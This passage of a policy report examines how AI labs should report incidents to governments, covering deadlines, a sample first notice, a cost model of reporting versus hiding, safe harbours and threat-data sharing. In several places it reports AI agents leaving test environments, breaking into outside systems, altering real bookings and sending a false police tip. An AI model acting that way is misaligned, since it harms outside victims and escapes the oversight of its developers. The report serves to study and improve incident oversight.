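The task force's leaders also include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that can sue companies for deceiving consumers. A lab that reports to the task force may therefore be reporting to an intelligence chief, a defence official and a regulator at once. The government could reduce this problem by publishing a rule on who may read a report and what they may use it for.

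### CAISSI and the state offices

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would be the obvious technical recipient. Its staff test models, so they could try to reproduce a reported failure and check whether other companies' models do the same, and it has no power to fine anyone. But the White House's request for informal reports, which PBS News covered in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), has cast doubt on its independence.

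The informality is a large part of the problem, because a lab can't tell who might read its report. If a law made CAISSI answer to the White House, the lab would know this and could write its report accordingly. Nobody has shown that CAISSI passed on a confidential incident report. But a lab has to decide how candid to be before it knows how officials will behave, so doubts about the centre's independence can make reports less candid even if its staff act properly. The centre's small budget is a separate worry, since reproducing an agent's failure can take a lot of computing power.

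At the state level, California sends reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which can coordinate a disaster response but would probably need outside help to judge whether a model had deceived its developer. New York's 2025 text sent reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Later amendments create an AI office in the Department of Financial Services, which already takes cyber incident reports from banks and insurers. That experience should help with forms, deadlines and confidentiality, but less with understanding why an agent left its test environment.

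Neither state can do much about an attacker abroad, and neither has the federal government's access to classified intelligence. But both are backed by laws, and Michael's process so far is not.

### An AI-ISAC

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised an AI-ISAC, a centre led by the Department of Homeland Security that would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Seventeen months later, the centre still doesn't appear to have been set up.

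The closest thing to it is a coordination group that the White House announced in July 2026, apparently the clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle. AI developers and providers of essential services use it to share software flaws they have found and to avoid duplicating each other's work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open-source models. Because it deals with software flaws, a lab whose agent had sent a false tip to the police would have little reason to report the incident to it.

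One argument for a centre devoted to AI is that most existing ISACs each serve the victims in a single industry. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a hospital, a bank and a water company, each victim may report to a different centre, and only the lab has a record connecting the three attacks. A centre that included the lab and the three industries could match the lab's account data with the victims' evidence.

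Such a centre could also reach companies that the Frontier Model Forum's exchange leaves out. The exchange covers six large firms, while many others build agents on those firms' models or run models whose weights anyone can download. These other companies may see an attack that the original developer can't, and may need the warning just as much.

More members would also make leaks more likely. A lab might describe a new jailbreak to five competitors who have signed an agreement, but not to 300 companies it has never dealt with. An AI-ISAC would probably need a small inner group for dangerous details and a larger one for warnings. Even then, the labs might keep the best information in the Forum's exchange and send the new centre little of value.

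### A threat fusion centre

A fusion centre combines information from organisations that normally keep it separate, in this case intelligence agencies and AI labs. Hersman (2026) argues for one in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* by describing what happened when government and industry had no such arrangement.

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the cause was a jailbreak that worked only in narrow circumstances. The two sides reached an agreement, and Anthropic restored access on 30 June. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the players, lacking shared facts, made up the rules as they went.

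Hersman is more worried about biological attacks than cyberattacks. Companies and governments have had a lot of practice sharing information about cyberattacks because they are common. Biological attacks are rare, and government and the AI industry have no comparable channels for sharing information about them. Agencies' information about states or groups seeking biological weapons is also highly classified.

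For example, an intelligence agency might know that a foreign weapons programme is stuck on one step in growing a particular virus. A lab might see a customer ask a series of questions about the same step and, not knowing why they matter, take the customer for an ordinary researcher. The agency wouldn't know about the questions. In a fusion centre, a lab employee with a security clearance could learn what to look for, search the lab's records and tell the agency only about the accounts that match.

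Other organisations have reached similar conclusions. According to Hersman, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. Agreement among think tanks is weaker evidence than a working centre would be. The proposal also has two difficulties.

One consideration is whether labs trust the recipient. Hersman describes the government's treatment of Anthropic as seemingly punitive and arbitrary. In June, officials took a company's best models off the market because of a jailbreak, and since October they have asked companies to report jailbreaks. A lab could reasonably fear that an honest report will cost it weeks of sales.

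The other is secrecy, which could keep warnings from the people who need them. If only a dozen cleared employees are allowed to know about a threat, the engineers who have to fix the model may not be among them. A fusion centre is therefore better suited to deliberate misuse by spies and weapons programmes than to most of the 2026 incidents, where the agents had no hidden sponsor and the affected organisations needed someone to contact them directly.

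### The deadlines

| Rule | Event | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Any incident the act covers | 72 hours | The state |
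| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | A person's death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | AI Office |

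The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to report "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines in days, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has longer to report a death than a power cut. This is probably because a power cut may still be spreading and officials can act to limit it, while it can take days to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death.

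Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. Counting from that date, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's 72-hour limit, 25 July under the code's five-day limit and 4 August under California's 15-day limit. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

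Anthropic found the false murder tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. If all three rules had applied, New York would have required a report by 1 October, while California and the EU would have allowed until 13 October, six days after Anthropic told the police.

### A short notice first

A short deadline gets officials involved while they can still help, but the lab knows very little at that point. Allowing more time produces a better account, though it may arrive after the incident has ended. The usual solution is staged reporting, in which the lab sends a brief early notice and a fuller account later. Wei and Heim think this may suit severe AI incidents, because officials can decide whether to respond while the lab continues to investigate.

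Under the EU code, a company follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California lets a developer amend its report when it learns more, but doesn't require it to.

A first notice can fit on one page. This example concerns a fictional lab, Larkfield AI, whose agent was practising on a simulated freight-booking site.

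| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Larkfield AI, incident lead on call, with a phone line that someone answers day and night |
| Reference | LF-2027-014. Larkfield has saved the logs, model version and test settings under this number. |
| Sent | 3 March 2027, 14:00 UTC |
| Timeline | The agent first logged in on 1 March at 22:10. Larkfield noticed on 3 March at 09:40 and stopped the agent at 09:55. |
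| What happened | During an internal test, an agent left the simulated site, logged in to a real freight company's system and changed at least 14 bookings. |
| Method | The agent used a password that it found on a public web page. |
| Harm | No known injuries. Larkfield reached the freight company's security team at 11:30, and they are checking the bookings. |
| Not yet known | Why the agent left the simulated site, whether other test runs did the same, and whether any goods went to the wrong place |
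| Help needed | A security contact at a port whose network address also appears in the logs |
| Who may see this | Agencies that need to act. Please don't tell other labs until the freight company has changed its passwords. |
| Next update | 6 March, or sooner if Larkfield finds another affected system |

Larkfield sent this a little over four hours after noticing the problem. The notice doesn't explain the agent's behaviour, because nobody at Larkfield understands it yet. It leaves out the password, the agent's instructions and anything about how Larkfield trained the model. The port doesn't need any of that to start checking its own systems.

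The reference number lets an investigator ask later for the records behind the notice, and Larkfield can't easily claim that it has lost them. The fuller account would name the model, describe its tools and safeguards, give the number of other runs Larkfield had searched, and list the changes Larkfield had made.

Some first notices will be wrong. Larkfield may later find that the agent changed 19 bookings, or that an employee made some of the changes. If officials treat every correction as an admission of false reporting, labs will delay their first notice until they are certain. A sensible rule would penalise a lab for leaving out something it knew, but not for an honest estimate that it later corrected.

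### One report, several recipients

Suppose one of the changed bookings had sent a dangerous chemical to the wrong dock, where it killed a worker. Larkfield might owe reports to California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours and the EU AI Office within ten days. The White House would expect to hear immediately. The port might have to file its own report under CIRCIA once that law's duties take effect.

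If each of Larkfield's four reports took two people half a day, the lab would lose four person-days of work, probably from the same people who were searching the logs for other victims. The reports could also differ. Larkfield would tell New York about 14 bookings on the third day and the AI Office about 19 on the tenth, and a lawyer could present the difference as an attempt to mislead. Anyone adding up the authorities' figures might also count one death four times.

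The Coast Guard's National Response Center, another US reporting system, deals with this problem through a single intake point. Wei and Heim describe how it takes reports of oil and chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then routes them to the agencies responsible. The person reporting a spill therefore doesn't need to know which agency handles it.

An AI intake point could work similarly. Larkfield would file one notice, and the intake staff would number it and record when it arrived. They would send the network addresses to CISA, the account of the death to California, and the technical description to a body that can test the model. If the notice mentioned a biological weapon, it would go only to people with the right clearance. Larkfield would send any corrections to the same intake point.

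The time stamp would have to count as meeting every recipient's deadline, or labs would keep filing separately to be safe. SB 53 already allows something similar. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and a developer can then comply with SB 53 by following it. But the federal rule doesn't have to require that California receive the report, so the designation could reduce a lab's paperwork while leaving the state unaware of the incident.

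Duplicate reports are wasteful only when one company has to repeat itself. Reports of the same incident from different people can be valuable. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one main system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added information to another 7%. In Larkfield's case, the port may know where the chemical went, while Larkfield knows what the agent was trying to do. An intake point should link their reports and keep both.

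Members of the public will often complain to a company before contacting an agency. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. Labs and the companies that sell access to their models therefore need their own complaint forms and a way to pass serious complaints to the intake point.

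A single intake point would also concentrate the risks. A spy who broke into it could read about the weaknesses of every major lab's models, and a lab that distrusted the people running it would have nowhere else to report. It would therefore be a mistake to put the intake point in the White House just because Michael's team is already designing a process there. A body without enforcement powers would be a better host, under a law that specifies who may receive each type of report. That body could also record every official who opens a report and let the lab inspect the record, with exceptions for criminal investigations.

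## Balancing traceability against coercion

An intake point receives nothing from a lab that chooses not to report. A government can make silence less attractive or reporting more attractive, but some threats make both less attractive. A simple calculation shows when each approach works.

### When it pays to report

Suppose a lab discovers that one of its agents has broken into a stranger's server. In this invented example, reporting the break-in costs the lab $1 million, of which $400,000 is staff time and compensation for the server's owner and $600,000 is fines and other official pressure. If the lab hides the break-in and someone exposes it, the lab loses $5 million. The chance of exposure is 10%, so hiding costs $500,000 on average. A lab that cares only about its own costs will hide the break-in.

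Any one of three changes would reverse this. If the government dropped the fines and the pressure, the loss from reporting would fall to 4, below the average loss of 5 from hiding. If the chance of exposure rose to 30%, the average loss from hiding would rise to 15. If the loss from exposure rose to 120, the average loss from hiding would rise to 12.

But the lab knows about the break-in only because it searched its logs. If it hadn't searched and someone else had exposed the break-in, the lab would have lost only 20, because it would have covered nothing up. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss from not searching is 2.

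| Situation | Report | Hide | Don't look | A lab that already knows | A lab that can choose whether to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 2 | Hides | Doesn't look |
| Reporting costs 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Reports | Doesn't look |
| Exposure rises to 30% | 10 | 15 | 6 | Reports | Doesn't look |
| Penalty for hiding rises to 120 | 10 | 12 | 2 | Reports | Doesn't look |
| Reporting costs 4 and exposure rises to 30% | 4 | 15 | 6 | Reports | Looks and reports |
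| Reporting costs 4 and exposed ignorance costs 50 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Reports | Looks and reports |

Each of the three changes affects a lab that already knows about an incident, but none of them alone gets a lab to look for incidents. Let R be the loss from reporting an incident, p the chance of exposure, H the loss if a cover-up is exposed, and I the loss if an incident the lab never noticed is exposed. A lab looks for incidents and reports them only if R is less than both pH and pI.

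The heavy penalty makes looking less attractive. At the starting point, a lab that looks and finds something can hide it at an average cost of 5. With the penalty at 120, its lowest-cost option after looking is to report, at a cost of 10, while not looking still costs 2. Kolt and colleagues warned of this danger, that labs might run fewer tests.

Traceability raises p, the only one of these quantities that affects both whether labs hide incidents and whether they look for them. For example, if agents had been required to identify themselves and their developer to every website they visited, the Philadelphia police could have traced the false murder tip in July, whether or not Anthropic had read the transcript.

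Coercion can remove the incentive to report. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 2% chance that officials will respond to an honest report by blocking its foreign sales, which would cost it 300. This raises the expected cost of reporting from 10 to 16. Hiding the incident costs only 12 on average, even with the penalty at 120, so the lab goes back to hiding. A threat helps if it applies only to labs that hide incidents, but it backfires if honest labs think it could be used against them too.

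### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out what a lab gains by knowing about its own failures. A lab that finds a fault can fix it before it ruins a product launch. If fixing it early is worth 3, the net loss from looking and reporting in the table's second row is 1, and the lab looks after all.

It also assumes that exposure is equally likely whether or not the lab knows about the incident. In practice, a search that finds an incident leaves traces, because somebody read the transcript, told a manager and perhaps wrote about it in a group chat, and anyone who knows might later talk. Hiding a known incident is therefore probably riskier than never having looked, which again gives the lab a reason not to look.

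A lab is also made up of people with different views and motives. An engineer may want to call the victim while a lawyer wants to wait, and some people will report because they think it is right. Labs deal with the same officials for years, and an official who catches a lab hiding one incident will doubt its later assurances. The model predicts only what a lab would do and doesn't account for the harm to the owner of the server.

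Anthropic's July review of 141,006 test runs is a useful check on the model. No law clearly required the review, and under the model's starting numbers Anthropic should not have done it. OpenAI's announcement might have changed those numbers, because afterward a lab could hardly claim that nobody had thought of looking. Or Anthropic might have wanted to know. The model fits either explanation, so the review can't confirm it. Nobody knows the real chance of exposure, because nobody can count the incidents that stayed hidden.

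### "Not optional"

On 9 October, Anthropic told the White House's Super Intelligence Force about the visa applications and other incidents. The task force's leaders issued a statement the same day, which Curi and colleagues printed in full. They called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". They expected Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public at once, and to provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed. They also told every lab to report immediately and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and warned that they would not tolerate delays.

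The leaders named no penalty and cited no statute. They mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the labs, apparently the accord that President Trump and six companies had signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a two-page voluntary agreement that creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The accord asks for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. None of these measures requires the labs to notify the government.

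Much of what the task force asked for was reasonable. Anthropic had known about the visa applications for at least eight days, and the State Department could fairly expect to have heard sooner. But the statement probably made both reporting and hiding incidents riskier for labs. The next lab to find something similar will remember that senior officials publicly called Anthropic's conduct fraudulent on the same day it came forward. In law, that word usually implies an intention to deceive.

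Requiring full public disclosure also makes confidential reporting harder. Anthropic left some names out of its own report because the organisations concerned asked it to. A lab that has to disclose an incident publicly right away can't give the victim time to fix the vulnerability first.

It is hard to say whether the statement led to more reports or fewer, because a report that a lab decides not to send leaves no record. The accord may do more about labs that don't look for problems, since an outside auditor who asks how a lab monitors its tests makes it harder for the lab to remain ignorant. But the accord is unclear about what happens to a company that doesn't comply, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). A lab that chooses its own auditor can also choose an undemanding one.

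### Export controls and the fear of being singled out

Emil Michael, who is designing the labs' reporting process, has been more specific about possible consequences. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael promised in an interview to use executive tools, including export controls, to curb the behaviour of AI companies that don't cooperate with the government. Export controls require companies to get official permission before selling certain technology abroad. For a lab with many foreign customers, losing that permission could cost far more than a fine.

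This threat could deter labs from concealing break-ins by increasing the penalty for doing so. But "cooperate" covers much more than incident reports. A lab could report every incident on time and still annoy officials by opposing a bill or refusing a defence contract. If export permission depends on officials' general view of a company, an honest report gives them one more reason to refuse permission.

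Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that government bodies might selectively target it because of its positions on AI policy, through investigations, licensing restrictions or action against its employees' visas (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). The visa threat could matter in practice because, according to US immigration data, the government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries, skilled foreign workers on temporary visas, for Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years.

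Companies list many unlikely dangers in these filings so that investors can't later sue them for failing to disclose a risk. The warning is therefore evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought the risk worth mentioning, not that anyone has acted on it. But officials do have such powers, since the government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In August, an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53. The two positions are compatible because a company can be liable for causing an event that it was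 not required to report to the state.

Hoefer explains that lawsuits threaten candour because a good incident report sets out what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish: what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. OpenAI's technical report on the breach, for example, describes the warnings that staff saw before the break-in and gives the date when the company resumed its hacking tests. These details would help a lawyer prove that the breach was foreseeable.

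OpenAI might well have faced a lawsuit even if it had published much less, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and found an OpenAI address in its logs. OpenAI's candour probably affected the strength of the case more than whether there was one. A lab whose incident nobody else has noticed is in a worse position, because its report could lead to a lawsuit that would not otherwise have happened.

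### Relief in November and December

The task force met again on 12 November, and accounts of what it decided differ. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an administration statement that members "discussed options" for getting critical infrastructure operators to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported that the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

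Both accounts may be right. Reuters wrote the day after the meeting, and the task force could have turned its discussion into advice by 23 November, when the summary of the newsletter appeared.

In a memo dated 7 December, the White House told regulatory agencies to "immediately review" their policies on reporting and to encourage voluntary sharing, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Agencies should also propose ways to reduce the liability a report can bring, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026). Companies still have to fix the flaws they report.

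A lab whose agent has attacked someone may not qualify for this legal relief. The memo concerns threats to companies, and the November proposals were for companies that had been attacked. Hugging Face would easily qualify, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI would. At the same November meeting, Michael gave a progress report on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and Reuters mentions no promise of legal relief for those developers.

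The memo also covers incidents that companies have no legal obligation to disclose. In October the task force called labs' notifications "not optional", but they still look legally voluntary, since an accord that creates no requirements can't easily make them compulsory. A lab's lawyers would want written confirmation that notification is voluntary before relying on that reading.

Federal agencies can promise only to limit their own actions. They can't withdraw California's lawsuit or stop a victim from suing. Blocking those suits would take an act of Congress, and Congress has been extending the 2015 act's protections for a few months at a time.

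The relief may still help by simplifying reporting. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a federal count of 22 agencies with rules on reporting cyber incidents, which use 13 forms and ten websites. Only three of the agencies accept another agency's form. Healey thinks attempts to merge the rules will fail until governments work out what decision each report should inform. Working that out would also make reports less risky to send. To warn a victim, for example, officials need the victim's network address and the time of the attack, but not the name of the manager who approved the test.

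### What the law can protect

"Safe harbour" can mean several promises, and labs and their critics often have different ones in mind. The weakest is that nobody will punish a company for the act of reporting. A stronger promise limits the penalty for what the company reports. The strongest bars lawsuits over the incident, so that even a victim can't recover its losses.

A law can also limit what others may do with the report itself. CIRCIA, the US law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, keeps a company's report out of evidence in court, along with any document the company created solely to prepare it. Records created for other reasons aren't protected, even if the company attaches them to the report. For example, a plaintiff can still demand an email that an engineer wrote about the break-in on the day it happened.

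A lab's explanation of why its agent attacked a server is an opinion, and the lab may soften it if a court could read it. The agent's log records what happened, and in most of the 2026 cases it was the only complete record. A law that protected the explanation but not the log would preserve traceability with little loss of candour. If it protected the log too, a victim might have no way to prove its case.

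Confidentiality addresses labs' fear that competitors and journalists will read their incident reports, and SB 53 already exempts these reports from public records requests. Confidentiality does much less to protect labs from pressure by officials, because officials read the reports.

Full anonymity would protect a reporter from officials too, but nobody could ask the reporter follow-up questions, such as what the agent did next. Anonymity suits individual employees better than companies, because an employee can send a tip about a hidden incident and an investigator can then go to the company for the records.

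Whistleblower channels of this kind encourage labs to report incidents by raising the chance that concealment is exposed. In the model, if they raise that chance from 10% to 30%, a lab that knows of an incident reports it, even if no employee ever uses the channel. SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The European AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025.

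California's protection is narrow, though. An engineer on another team who came across the false murder tip might not qualify because of their job, and one false tip is very unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. Other employment laws may help, but employees shouldn't have to compare statutes before deciding whether to speak up.

### How NASA handles pilots' mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), combines several of these protections. It grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

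The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over them, to collect the reports instead. NASA began doing so in 1976.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude. The pilot sends NASA a form, with name and contact details on a separate strip. Analysts who have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics read the account and may call the pilot, for example to ask whether a confusing chart contributed to the mistake. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of the report, without keeping a copy of the name.

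Next, NASA removes the names of people and companies from the account and makes any other details that could identify the flight less specific. The public database gives the month and a six-hour period instead of the exact date and time. If the chart was confusing, NASA can alert its publisher. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity in breach of its promise.

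The FAA's rules forbid it to use these reports in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. NASA leaves the names in accident and crime reports. It sends both kinds to the FAA, and also sends accident reports to the accident investigators and crime reports to the Justice Department.

The FAA may also learn of the wrong altitude from radar, and it can still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

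- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it

The time limit deals with one of the problems in the model. The ten days start when the pilot *should* have known, so a pilot can't keep the protection by choosing not to notice.

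Aviation has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reporting system. The system does show that many people will report their own mistakes if the agency makes a clear promise and keeps it.

### The same rules for a lab

If similar rules had covered OpenAI's staff in 2026, an engineer who saw agents reaching the internet in late May could have reported it to a neutral body with little to fear. The responders who handled the June alert and those who found agents in control of an internal service on 5 July could have done the same. The protection would have ended once the agents broke into Hugging Face, because that would have been the equivalent of an accident.

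This gives a lab a reason to report a warning early, before it becomes an incident. It would not have helped in June if nobody recognised the warning, which may be what happened.

People would also disagree about what counts as "inadvertent". The rules would protect OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on 7 July if it was an honest misjudgement, but not if the company had decided to accept a known danger. Someone would have to read the company's internal messages to decide which it was.

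Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip just under ten days after finding it. But if Anthropic should have found it in August, by checking what its models typed into other people's websites, the protection would have expired long before anyone at the company knew about the tip.

Aviation is only a partial model for AI incident reporting, because pilots report as individuals about mistakes that could have killed them, while labs report as companies about risks that fall mostly on strangers. A system for AI labs modelled on NASA's might therefore work best if it started with individual engineers and left the formal notices to their employers.

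The FAA can also treat a pilot's account generously because it has other evidence, such as radar tracks. Outsiders have no comparable evidence about what AI agents do. In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA ask labs to keep tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer notes, and a safe harbour would be much less risky if the law made such logs a condition of using it.

### Negligent labs and their victims

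Critics of safe harbours object that they reward carelessness. A lab could run a dangerous test in which its agents damaged other people's systems, report it promptly and face no penalty. The people who spent a week repairing the damage would get only an apology. If the protection were broad enough, the lab might even take more risks, because it could rely on reporting to avoid punishment.

This objection is strong against the broadest kind of safe harbour, which bars victims from suing, but weaker against a waiver of official penalties. In the model, reporting costs the lab 10, of which 6 is fines and pressure from officials. Waiving the 6 lowers the cost to 4, which is low enough for a lab that knows about the incident to report it. The server's owner, who is the victim in this example, still gets compensated.

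A safe harbour could even help victims if it required the lab to tell them about the incident. A right to sue is little use to victims who don't know that anything happened, like two of the organisations that Anthropic's model broke into.

If an agent destroys a hospital's records, the lab could owe many millions in compensation and may hide the incident whatever the government does about fines. Legislators could cap compensation to encourage reporting, but victims would then bear any losses above the cap. Requiring labs to carry insurance seems fairer, because the hospital would be compensated and the lab's own loss would stay small enough for it to report. The insurer would also want to know how the lab monitors its agents before setting a price.

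Some conduct should get no protection. The FAA excludes deliberate violations and repeat offenders, and an AI law could also exclude labs that falsify logs or keep running a test after they know it is harming outsiders. The break-in where Claude kept going against a real target shouldn't by itself disqualify Anthropic, since nobody there knew at the time. It would be different if an employee had been watching and let it continue.

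### Reports as a political weapon

The opposite objection is that officials with access to reports may use them against companies they dislike. Every lab will eventually have embarrassing incidents. An administration that wants to hurt one lab can call that lab's report a national security matter and ignore similar reports from its rivals.

Nothing published so far shows that the task force's leaders have used an incident report to settle an unrelated dispute, and their October demands applied to all AI companies. But labs have to judge the risk in advance, and in the model, a 2% chance of a very large loss can outweigh a certain small saving.

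A rule against using reports as evidence works in court, where the other side has to show what it relied on, but it does little to prevent coercion elsewhere. An official who delays an export licence may not have to mention the lab's report and can cite a general security concern instead. The lab would never be able to prove that the report led to the delay.

Protection against this misuse has to cover an agency's decision to restrict a lab as well as the lab's report. If an agency restricts a lab's sales within, say, a year of receiving its report, a law could require the agency to give written reasons and let a court check whether it treated other labs the same way. An inspector general could also publish how many reports each lab filed and how many led to action against it. These checks would slow officials down in a real emergency, so the law would need to let them act first and explain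 within days.

Protection for labs that report incidents can also go too far. If a lab could block any restriction by citing a recent report, it would have a reason to file one whenever it expected trouble. Officials should remain free to act on what they learn from logs, victims or their own tests, even when a report covers the same event.

### Reading users' conversations

A broad duty to report misuse would put users' privacy at risk, and labs may not object to that very strongly. To find a criminal among its customers, a lab has to examine what customers type, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. The duty would push labs to read more of these conversations and send more of them to the government. Innocent users could be reported too, because a journalist asking how a ransomware gang recruits its members can look a lot like a recruit if the lab sees only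 the questions.

This problem has already come up in US law on images of child sexual abuse, which requires online services to report the images they find but not to search for them. One reason is that, under the Constitution, a court might treat a company as the government's agent if the government ordered it to search its customers' files, and the search could then require a warrant.

So there is a limit to how far legislators can go in penalising labs that don't look for incidents. This limit matters much less for tests. When a lab runs its own agents on its own computers, the logs usually contain no private customer conversations, so a law can reasonably require the lab to read them. Almost all of the 2026 incidents arose in such runs. A legislature could require close monitoring of tests and internal agents and leave the monitoring of customers' conversations mostly voluntary.

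Even voluntary monitoring needs legal protection. According to The Express Tribune, industry values the 2015 act partly because it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. If the act lapses, some companies may monitor their systems less closely and share less of what they find.

A sensible default would be for labs to report the pattern of an attack but withhold customers' conversations, unless investigators have a warrant or someone's life is in danger. Labs could also publish how often the government requests customers' data and how many accounts they hand over. Customers would then at least be able to see if a system for reporting rogue agents was being used to watch them.

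## Preparing threat data that can be shared safely

To report the pattern of an attack without disclosing customers' conversations, a lab has to rewrite its findings before sharing them. How much its analysts can remove depends on the kind of data and what the recipient is supposed to do with it.

### What AI threat data consist of

Account and payment patterns can show that several customers are probably one group. These patterns are most useful to other labs, because the group may try to use their models next. Police and banks can sometimes follow the payments. But the patterns contain personal data, and the name on a card may belong to someone whose identity the group stole.

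Technical traces are what an attack leaves on computers, such as a malicious file or the address of a server. Any network defender can use them, even one who has never worked with an AI model. They are usually the least sensitive kind of threat data, although the attackers may have hijacked the server from an innocent business.

A description of a tactic explains how people misuse a model, for instance by asking for a harmful program in small pieces that each look innocent. Such descriptions can help other labs, companies that build products on the models, and outside researchers. More detail makes them more dangerous, because readers could reuse the exact wording of a successful trick. Labs already publish general descriptions. The Future of Life Institute listed eight such reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, along with others from Anthropic and Google.

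Labs also look for signs that someone is stealing or copying a model. A thief can break in and take the weights, or a competitor can copy much of what the model does through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Signs of distillation might include hundreds of accounts working through similar questions around the clock. Other labs can check for the same accounts, and governments may want to know if the copier is foreign. But a detailed description of the signs helps copiers avoid them, and a suspected copier may turn out to be a university running a large experiment.

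In a capability warning, a lab tells others that its model can now do something dangerous, before anyone has misused it. A government could respond by asking software makers to speed up their security fixes, and other labs could test their own models for the same ability. But the warning also reveals to thieves which model is worth stealing and to competitors how far the lab has got. If the ability concerns biological weapons, the evidence for it may be dangerous too.

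Google DeepMind's commitment to give such warnings was weaker than Anthropic's promise to notify the US government. In a statement quoted by the Future of Life Institute in November 2025, Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share relevant information" with the authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company would judge whether the risk was unmitigated and whether telling the authorities would help. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

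### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The three categories in the Forum's sharing agreement cover several of these kinds of data. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and ways to corrupt a model's training data. The threats category includes information about who is trying to break into a model. Capabilities of concern include helping with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and acting autonomously.

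The agreement also lists nine permitted uses, according to the Frontier Model Forum. For example, a lab that receives a set of jailbreaks may test its own models against them or generate artificial training examples to fix the weakness. Restricting use to safety and security purposes may be hard to enforce, because examples that teach a model to recognise malicious code could also make it better at ordinary programming.

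Outsiders know only in outline what members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged. The Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has used shared material to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity. It plans to pilot sharing with developers outside its membership, and to give others some tools it considers too sensitive to publish.

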